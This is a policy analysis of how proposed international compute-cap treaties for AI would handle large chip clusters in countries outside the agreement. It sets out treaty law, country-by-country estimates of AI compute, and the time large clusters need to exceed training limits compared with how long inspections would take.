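# Compute clusters in countries outside a proposed international AI agreement

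## What the draft agreements say, and what a non-party cluster is

An international agreement to limit AI would commit countries to keep the training of AI models below a set size and to let others check that they do. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several. Most state the limit in computing power because the chips are costly, come from a few manufacturers and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. But a country that declines to join can still buy or make chips.

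Suppose the United States and China agree to cap AI training. A third country, which took no part in the talks and has signed nothing, then fills a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. It has broken no promise, and the agreement gives the two powers no right to inspect the building, which is not on their list of declared sites. Their options depend largely on what they promised each other about countries outside the agreement, and the drafts differ a great deal on this. One includes cyber and military attack as a last resort, while another has almost nothing on such countries.

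### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known come from the American company NVIDIA, whose H100 is the usual standard of comparison. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the most advanced AI chips are under 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule limited to them would therefore leave phones, cars and nearly all office computing unaffected. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips working together. A cluster is a set of chips that share a site or a fast network.

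Two measures are easy to confuse. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic steps, and a cap on training limits the total number of steps in one training run. The capacity of a cluster is a rate, the number of steps it can perform each second, and the usual unit is the H100-equivalent: the capacity of one H100 chip. Time connects the two:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak actually reached × seconds of training

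In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long computations would take on a small cluster of 16 H100s. They define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, but the estimate assumes the faster 8-bit format and chips that reach half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, the cluster would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

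If the third country's 50,000 chips are H100s, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in under four minutes and 10^24 in under six hours. Three months of training would use nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which such a cluster could perform in less than five days. Large clusters lose time to breakdowns and to traffic between chips, but even at a quarter of the assumed speed this one would reach 10^24 FLOP within a day. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster's chips would cost about $1.6 billion, not counting the building and its power supply.

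An agreement also needs a rule for what counts as one cluster, or owners could split a large one on paper. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Each member country would give an international technical body a registry of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days. The registry would list the location, type and number of the chips and the connections between them.

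A non-party cluster is one that is large enough for the registry but is in a country that has not joined the agreement and so has no duty to declare it. Unregistered compute also includes smuggled chips and chips that a member hides on its own territory. Hidden chips raise a different legal problem because the member is violating the agreement. The draft makes each member answerable for clusters "within their jurisdiction". This clearly covers clusters on a member's territory, but it is less clear whether it covers a data centre that one of its companies owns abroad. If an American cloud company installs the 50,000 chips in a country that has not joined, the text ought to specify whether the United States must declare them.

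### Why the treaty does not bind the third country

A party is a country that has accepted an agreement and is bound by it; every other country is a non-party. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties are made and applied, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State" unless that state consents. Under Article 35, a treaty clause imposes a duty on a non-party only if the parties intended it to and the non-party expressly accepts the duty in writing. Under Article 36, a non-party is presumed to assent to a right until it indicates otherwise, so a coalition can extend a benefit to a country that stays silent.

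Article 38 also allows that a treaty rule may come to bind outsiders as customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. A compute cap that no group of countries has yet adopted is far from having that status. Article 18 covers a country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification but has not yet ratified it. Until the country makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which might well include building a very large training cluster. This duty does not apply to a country that never signed.

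An agreement binds only its parties, even if it declares that no country may train above the cap. Drafters therefore write clauses about non-parties as promises among the parties. If each party promises not to sell chips to non-parties, for example, a non-party is affected when its supplier stops delivering.

Definitions can have a similar effect. Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues presumes that unauthorised AI development that violates the training limits is aimed at artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The article makes no exception for non-parties. Less than six hours into the third country's first large run, the parties could therefore regard the country as trying to build superintelligence. The draft allows sanctions and, at the extreme, the use of force in response to evidence of such an attempt. The country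 could answer that it never accepted the limits and so could not have violated them. A presumption agreed among the parties cannot settle whether the rest of international law would allow their response.

Some non-parties may accept an agreement's obligations without joining it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI.

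### The drafts

The most complete draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. MIRI published it in November 2025. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, it bans further training above 10^23. The 10^24 cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and each would hold a veto.

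MIRI's draft is also the most useful one for a drafter concerned with non-parties. Parties would refuse them chips and chip-making equipment, could impose sanctions, and could as a last resort take "protective action", which includes sabotage and force. Parties could keep owning and using large clusters under supervision. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years before the next country did. Those estimates are based on how far behind other developers were in 2025. They also expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states, because of the two countries' influence and their lead in AI. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a country-by-country assessment.

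The draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is two years older than the MIRI draft and much shorter. It also sets a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Moratorium Threshold, and it requires regulation of systems above 10^21. The two drafts count operations differently, however. The Miotti-Wasil draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats could argue that its operations do not count. The MIRI draft closes that gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The Miotti-Wasil draft has few provisions that concern non-parties. Parties must report suspected dangerous development to the United Nations Security Council, and any country may join. The parties also undertake to work towards spreading the benefits of safe AI globally,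 but this gives a non-party no reason to sign.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips in quantity only if they met international safeguards. An international AI agency would set the safeguards and check whether countries met them, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated, as tax havens attract money. The paper is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. It contains no treaty text and sets no cap of its own, but it uses 10^26 FLOP as a reference point because that was then the common threshold for closer scrutiny in national rules.

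This makes the treatment of outsiders central to the scheme, which needs few members to work because the companies that dominate the supply chain are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield concedes that denial encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. He also concedes that it lets only some countries hold the technology, a long-standing complaint against the NPT.

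In March 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with human extinction, published its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which it had first proposed in *TIME* magazine the year before. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the provisions. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose and revise a compute threshold, for which the provisions give no number. Developers above the threshold would have to pass audits, and if the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the work. The paper states that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. None of the provisions deals with countries that stay out, but the paper's review of incentives identifies trade and the sharing of benefits as the most promising ways to bring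 countries in.

The proposals in that review start regulating at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Any threshold will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the third country's 50,000 chips could do what would have taken 1.35 million at the start. Both the MIRI and the Miotti-Wasil drafts provide for revising their thresholds.

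Work in 2026 has mostly built on these texts. MIRI's *Summary*, from May, condenses the fifteen articles of its draft and adds a staged path to adoption that begins with modest US-Chinese commitments. In July, Scher and colleagues published the proposal in the proceedings of an academic conference. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit like MIRI's should end. The paper offers no treaty text but, unusually, assumes a specific membership, the NATO countries and China, with some weaker but capable states outside. In Finke's representative case, a party wants to leave because a non-party has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit. On that reasoning, a single large cluster outside can threaten the agreement before anyone has used the cluster to train a model.

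| | MIRI draft | Miotti-Wasil draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | None of its own | Left to safety institutes |
| Chip export ban | Yes | No | Yes, for countries not certified compliant | No |
| Wider trade measures | Yes, as sanctions | No | No | Discussed as an incentive, not a provision |
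| Benefits for joining | Supervised use of large clusters | None reserved for parties | Access to advanced chips | Discussed as an incentive, not a provision |
| Coercion of outsiders | Yes, up to force | Reports to the Security Council only | None beyond denial of chips | No |
| Withdrawal terms | 12 months' notice | 6 months' notice | None | None |

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

No governments have agreed with each other to limit the computation used to train AI models. Thresholds in existing law, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, impose extra duties on developers but do not cap this computation.

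Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year. They discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. At their second meeting, in Washington on September 25, the two sides agreed to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to create the channel. On either account, it would help the two governments warn each other but would not require either to do less AI training.

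At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

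Chips remain the harder subject for the United States and China. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen talks, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) includes chips and export controls among the large disputes still open. The MIRI draft depends on the two countries jointly withholding chips from others, but the United States is currently restricting chip exports to China.

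Some leaders of AI companies want to go further than the diplomats have. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, and legislation that would let government block risky training runs.

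## How much AI compute lies inside and outside a likely agreement

About 40 million H100-equivalents of AI chips are probably running in December 2026, with roughly 29 million in the United States, 4 million in China and 7 million everywhere else. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover more than four fifths of the world's AI compute. The 7 million H100-equivalents outside it would be enough for about 140 clusters the size of the third country's, which has 50,000.

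To work out how much AI compute lies inside and outside an agreement, a drafter multiplies the world total by the share held in the countries that stay out. Researchers can only estimate the total and the share, and the share also depends on how the drafter decides which country a chip belongs to.

### Location, ownership and use

There are three ways to assign a chip to a country: by its location, by the home country of its owner, or by the home country of whoever runs jobs on it. These methods often give different answers. In May 2025 a group of companies announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, were to operate its first gigawatt. Suppose Oracle owns 100,000 H100-equivalents there and rents them to a French developer. The chips are Emirati by location, American by ownership and French by use. If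 the United States and France have joined an agreement and the UAE has not, the cluster is outside the agreement by location but inside it by ownership and use.

The owner and user of the hardware also differ in most of the leading American projects. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the most detailed public data on AI chips, and most of the numbers in this section are based on its data. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders, since a customer can rent it from another continent.

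Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) similarly distinguishes between countries where AI supply companies have their headquarters and countries where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. According to Liu and Turobov, neither a company's headquarters nor the location of the work is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

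Location is the best starting point for counting compute outside an agreement, because the host government decides whether inspectors may enter and can seize the building or cut off its power, whoever owns the chips. Ownership also matters because a party to the agreement can give orders to its own companies abroad, but those orders may fail if the host objects. A training limit most directly concerns use, which is the hardest of the three to observe. At the end of 2025, the five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30 percent of the chips sold by then. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown by country for the other 70 percent.

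### The world total

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips delivered, mainly from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers five designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of capacity. It does not subtract retired chips, and some delivered chips may sit unused for months until a building is ready for them. Most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, whereas the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed. For most chips, the ratio to an H100 is about the same under both definitions, so the counts are comparable.

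*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the total AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during that year, which implies sales of about 13 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that growth continued through 2026, suppliers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents this year, and the cumulative total would pass 42 million at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December. With the lag of about three months between sale and use that Epoch AI assumes in its work on data centres, about 40 million should be running now.

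Data centres give a rough check on the world total. Epoch AI tracks 99 large sites whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five largest by power have 4.4 gigawatts and 4.85 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 million per gigawatt. At that ratio the 99 sites hold about 17 million, though the true figure is probably lower because older sites have less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which would make the world total 37 million. This total's match with the earlier estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI derives the 46 percent from its own sales data. The 90 percent confidence interval on coverage runs from 30 to 79 percent, which gives a world total between 22 million and 57 million. The low end is hard to believe because suppliers had already delivered 20 million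 a year ago.

An earlier snapshot gives a higher total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July the database had more than 60 sites with 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27 percent of deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million, but some of the sites were still under construction. Forty million is a fair working figure for December, and the results below can be scaled in proportion for a different total.

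### Shares by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate by location, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. It estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the other 18 percent in the rest of the world.

Customs records can put chips in the wrong country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A count based on Malaysia's records alone would treat the $3.2 billion difference as servers still in Malaysia. That is enough to buy around 100,000 chips at the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per H100.

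Counting by ownership gives about the same American share and a lower Chinese one. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of that compute is in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. The 71 percent leaves out other American owners, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. The dataset lists large American companies by name and Chinese customers as a group, so it gives no totals for Japan, India or the Gulf states.

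AI compute is harder to estimate for China than for any other large country. The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that another 660,000 had been smuggled into China by then, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The total is 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million sold. Official Chinese statistics imply a similar number for declared chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025 (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second) and a forecast of 1,037 by December. At 16-bit precision, these equal 0.8 million and 1.05 million H100s.

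China probably has between 3 and 4 million H100-equivalents running. Ten percent of today's 40 million would be 4 million, which may be too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as NVIDIA this year. Even if NVIDIA supplied all of the estimated 33 million, Huawei would add less than 1.3 million to the 1.8 million already in China. To reach 4 million, about a million more would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, legal imports and smuggling. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. Shipping them to the mainland would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents, since an H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed.

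China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11 percent by electrical power and about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. The second figure is lower because Chinese chips do less work per watt. A drafter who set quotas in megawatts would therefore overstate China's training capacity.

The same forecast assumes a European share of about 5 percent of world compute. This figure is based on a survey of known AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more, whose total capacity should reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of this year. After allowing for cooling, and using the ratio of compute to power at large American sites, 2 gigawatts is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of the world total. Much of the capacity is in the Nordic countries. The survey counts the UK and Norway as part of Europe, so the EU's share must be below 5 percent.

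Malaysia's largest site, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, has 473 megawatts of computing equipment. It was the world's fifth-largest AI data centre by power in a late-November snapshot from Epoch AI, though Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has since passed it. If it had as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as American sites, it would hold about half a million, or 1.3 percent of the world total. DayOne is based in Singapore and grew out of the foreign business of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, so a count by ownership would not assign the site to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said this month that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

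Japan, South Korea, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Russia have no comparable published shares for 2026. Together with Malaysia, Canada, Australia, Taiwan and all the smaller holders, they make up the 13 percent that remains after the United States, China and Europe. The table's split of that remainder is an assumption. It gives Malaysia 3 percent, about twice the share of the Nusajaya site, to allow for DayOne's second site at Kempas and for others. Russia's publicly known AI systems, which Yandex and Sber built before the export bans of 2022, are tiny by comparison and hold a few thousand older chips. Smuggled chips could raise Russia's total, but hardly enough to show up in the table.

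| Country or region | Share by location | H100-equivalents, December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 29 million | Customs estimate |
| China | 10% | 4 million | Customs estimate, probably high |
| Europe, including the EU and the UK | 5% | 2 million | Survey of data centres |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia | 5% | 2 million | Assumption |
| Malaysia | 3% | 1.2 million | Scaled up from one site |
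| Canada | 1% | 0.4 million | Assumption |
| India | 1% | 0.4 million | Assumption |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 1% | 0.4 million | Assumption |
| All others, including Russia | 2% | 0.8 million | Remainder |

Epoch AI's database of individual sites would be a better basis for estimating compute in the smaller countries, but it is incomplete. It mostly covers the United States, although it accepts smaller sites abroad to broaden its coverage. It generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it misses many below 100 megawatts. Outside the United States, building permits are often unavailable online. Epoch then has to rely mostly on satellite images, which seldom show who uses a site.

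### What has changed since early 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) is the usual baseline. Its dataset of about 500 systems covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 percent. The UK, Germany and Japan had long been strong in scientific supercomputing but now played only marginal roles. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) still used much the same split early this year, with the EU under 5 percent.

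Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses a later version of the same kind of data, covering 482 clusters, and calculates that the United States has 77.6 percent of the compute and China 10.8 percent. That fits the customs estimate, and Epoch AI's figures on Huawei make a falling Chinese share plausible. Some of the apparent fall may not be real, though. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data for its own charts, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so few systems can be verified. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also shows that the cluster database has not been updated since March, so the site and customs datasets are now the better sources.

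Individual sites have grown more than countries' shares of AI compute have changed. The largest system today, Colossus 2, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, up from 200,000 in the largest system in March 2025, Colossus 1. China's Horinger data centre, built with Huawei chips, had 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity when Epoch AI compared them in November. Malaysia, which has no large AI developer of its own, now hosts one of the biggest sites in the world.

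### Announced capacity

Future shares of compute depend on projects that may be late or never open. Europe 2031 lists announcements of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 4 in South Korea, and forecasts several sites of a few hundred megawatts in countries such as Malaysia and Japan. It includes these in its forecast for 2031 but doesn't date each project. The companies behind the UAE's Abu Dhabi campus said in 2025 that its first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. Europe 2031 also forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of European capacity by 2031, with 37 percent of it in France and a site of more than 500 megawatts in the UK.

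Announced power usually includes cooling and other overheads, which add about 30 percent at the sites Epoch AI tracks. After deducting these, each announced gigawatt would support about 850,000 H100-equivalents with today's chips. The UAE's plans would amount to 4.2 million H100-equivalents, Saudi Arabia's to 3 million, India's to 4.2 million and South Korea's to 3.4 million. Later chips will provide more compute for the same power, so these figures are low for the projects that are built, but some projects will not be built. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

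Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, with a bit less than 70 percent in the United States, 15 percent in China, slightly over 5 percent in Europe and 11 percent elsewhere. The total would grow more than tenfold from the start of this year, but regional shares would change only modestly. I found no comparable forecast for Russia.

### Five memberships

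The table below combines these shares with the working total of 40 million. The range in the fourth column keeps the shares fixed and varies the world total from 22 to 57 million. "Close allies" on the American side are Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Adding Russia on China's side would make no visible difference. The second row uses Finke's assumed membership and, for simplicity, treats all of Europe as inside NATO.

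| Members | Share outside | H100-equivalents outside | Range | Largest holders outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 18% | 7.2 million | 4.0–10.3 million | Europe, Asian allies, Malaysia |
| NATO and China | 12% | 4.8 million | 2.6–6.8 million | Asian allies, Malaysia |
| United States, China and close allies | 7% | 2.8 million | 1.5–4.0 million | Malaysia |
| United States and close allies, without China | 17% | 6.8 million | 3.7–9.7 million | China |
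| Nearly all countries, without Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | 4% | 1.6 million | 0.9–2.3 million | Malaysia |

The share of compute outside the agreement is a poor guide to the danger, because a country's ability to exceed a training limit depends on how many chips it has, however many there are elsewhere. The 4 percent outside amounts to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 32 clusters of 50,000. That is more than Colossus 2 holds and close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

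Two of the possible agreements cover nearly the same share of compute but pose quite different problems. An agreement between the United States and China leaves 7.2 million outside, spread over dozens of countries, many of them American allies. A US-led group without China leaves slightly less outside, but more than half of that is in China, which has its own chip industry and several leading developers. If China has 3 million rather than 4 million, the total outside that group falls to 5.8 million, but the problem is much the same.

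The third row is the most sensitive to the assumptions. If the allies outside Europe hold 3 percent of the world's compute instead of 6, and non-allies hold the difference, the amount outside rises from 2.8 million to 4 million. The figure in the last row depends almost entirely on Malaysia. Counting chips by their owner's country instead of their location would lower it to 0.8 million if companies from member countries own half the chips in the three states that stay out. But those companies might not be able to switch the chips off against the host's wishes.

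All of these numbers will soon be out of date. If the stock keeps growing at 2.5 times a year, the 1.6 million in the last row will become 4 million by the end of 2027, even if no country's share changes. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia completed all 8.5 gigawatts they have announced, they would add about 7 million H100-equivalents with today's chips, as much as the world outside the United States and China has now. Yet 8.5 gigawatts would be only 2.3 percent of the power that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, so a clause exempting countries with less than, say, 3 percent of world compute would exempt both.

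### Developers outside the United States and China

A country also needs people who can train a large model. Poleg finds from Epoch AI's database of notable models that, as of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Developers elsewhere are well behind, but several have trained models above the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

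A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six floating-point operations (FLOP) per model parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. By this rule, training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the proposed cap. LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in South Korea in 2025 with 32 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

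Mistral, in France, has the strongest record of these developers. Its Large 2 model, from July 2024, used roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, from sixteen months earlier. In December 2025 Mistral said it had trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s. Each of the five big American developers then had access to at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. It seems reasonable to guess that Mistral is one to two years behind the American developers, and that the Emirati and South Korean developers are two or more years behind. This guess is based mainly on models from 2025 and earlier, and training compute is only a rough proxy for ability.

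Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google and uses Google's chips. If the United States joined the agreement and the UK did not, DeepMind's expertise would be outside it, but most of its hardware would be covered. Canada has Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and Russia all have companies or institutes that train their own models, but none of them are near the frontier.

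Large chip stocks and skilled AI developers are often in different countries. Malaysia has perhaps 1.2 million H100-equivalents but no developer close to the frontier, while France has Mistral but far fewer chips. Among the states outside the near-universal agreement, the UAE comes closest to having both. It has a developer that passed the proposed cap three years ago and 5 gigawatts of announced capacity.

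## Whether a registry of members' clusters can support a credible limit

A registry shows the parties where their own large clusters are, but the credibility of the limit depends on the chips missing from the registry. A limit is credible to its parties if nobody can use unregistered compute to train a prohibited system before the parties notice and respond. A drafter therefore has to compare how long a prohibited training run would take with how long the parties would need to notice and respond.

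### How long a prohibited run takes

The formula that links chips to FLOP also gives the length of a run:

time = training FLOP / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format. The MIRI draft assumes 50 percent utilisation, meaning that chips run at half their peak speed, so each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. Ten thousand of them perform about 10^19 per second and need about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

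| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | over 100 years | over 100 years | over 100 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | over 100 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3.2 years | 26 years |
| 50,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months | 5 years |
| 500,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 months |
| 1,600,000 | 11 minutes | 18 hours | 7 days | 2 months |

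The 50,000 row represents the third country's data centre. The 500,000 row is roughly the size of Malaysia's Nusajaya site. The last row, 1.6 million, is the estimated total for Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which would have to pool all their chips to reach the times shown.

The last column is a rough guess at today's largest training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year. If that pace has held since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest runs now take around 8 × 10^27 FLOP. A million H100-equivalents could complete such a run in about three months, and OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so a run of that size is at least feasible.

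These times cover only the computation. Breakout time, the period from a country's decision to break or leave a limit until it has trained a prohibited system, also includes preparing data, testing the method on small models and recovering from failures. But a country could do much of that work before starting the training run, and outsiders might not see it.

The parties' reaction time is harder to estimate. Under the MIRI draft, a member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours once the United States and China have both approved the inspection. Even if both governments approved it the moment a 10^24 run began, ten thousand chips would have nearly finished the run by the 24-hour deadline. The coalition has no right to inspect sites in a non-party. With a cap of 10^24, the parties therefore cannot plan on interrupting a run and have to respond to the cluster itself, preferably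 while its owner is still building it.

A higher cap leaves more time to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a cap. MIRI's is the lowest. A proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets 10^25 operations, while Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others, both set 10^27. The third country would need about eight months to pass 10^27, which is long enough for negotiation and perhaps for sanctions to have some effect. The two plans also limit how fast a cluster may run. *A Narrow Path* allows 10^19 operations per second. At that speed a 10^27 run would take more than three years, but the limit applies only in countries that accept it.

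A higher cap is not necessarily safer, because the time a cluster needs to train a dangerous model depends on how much computation the model takes, not on the cap. If the danger begins at today's frontier, 8 × 10^27 FLOP, the third country would get there in about five years under any of these agreements. The parties could object after six hours under the MIRI draft, but would have to wait eight months under a 10^27 cap. The low cap gives an earlier warning, but it also produces many warnings about runs that threaten nobody, since any country with 1,000 chips could set one off in twelve days. Scher and colleagues accept these extra warnings because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

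The proposal applies similar arithmetic to members' own clusters. Its timetable would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in the group would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the larger clusters in each group are less well covered. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish a banned run in 31 hours and still not have been inspected a week later.

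### What better algorithms do to these times

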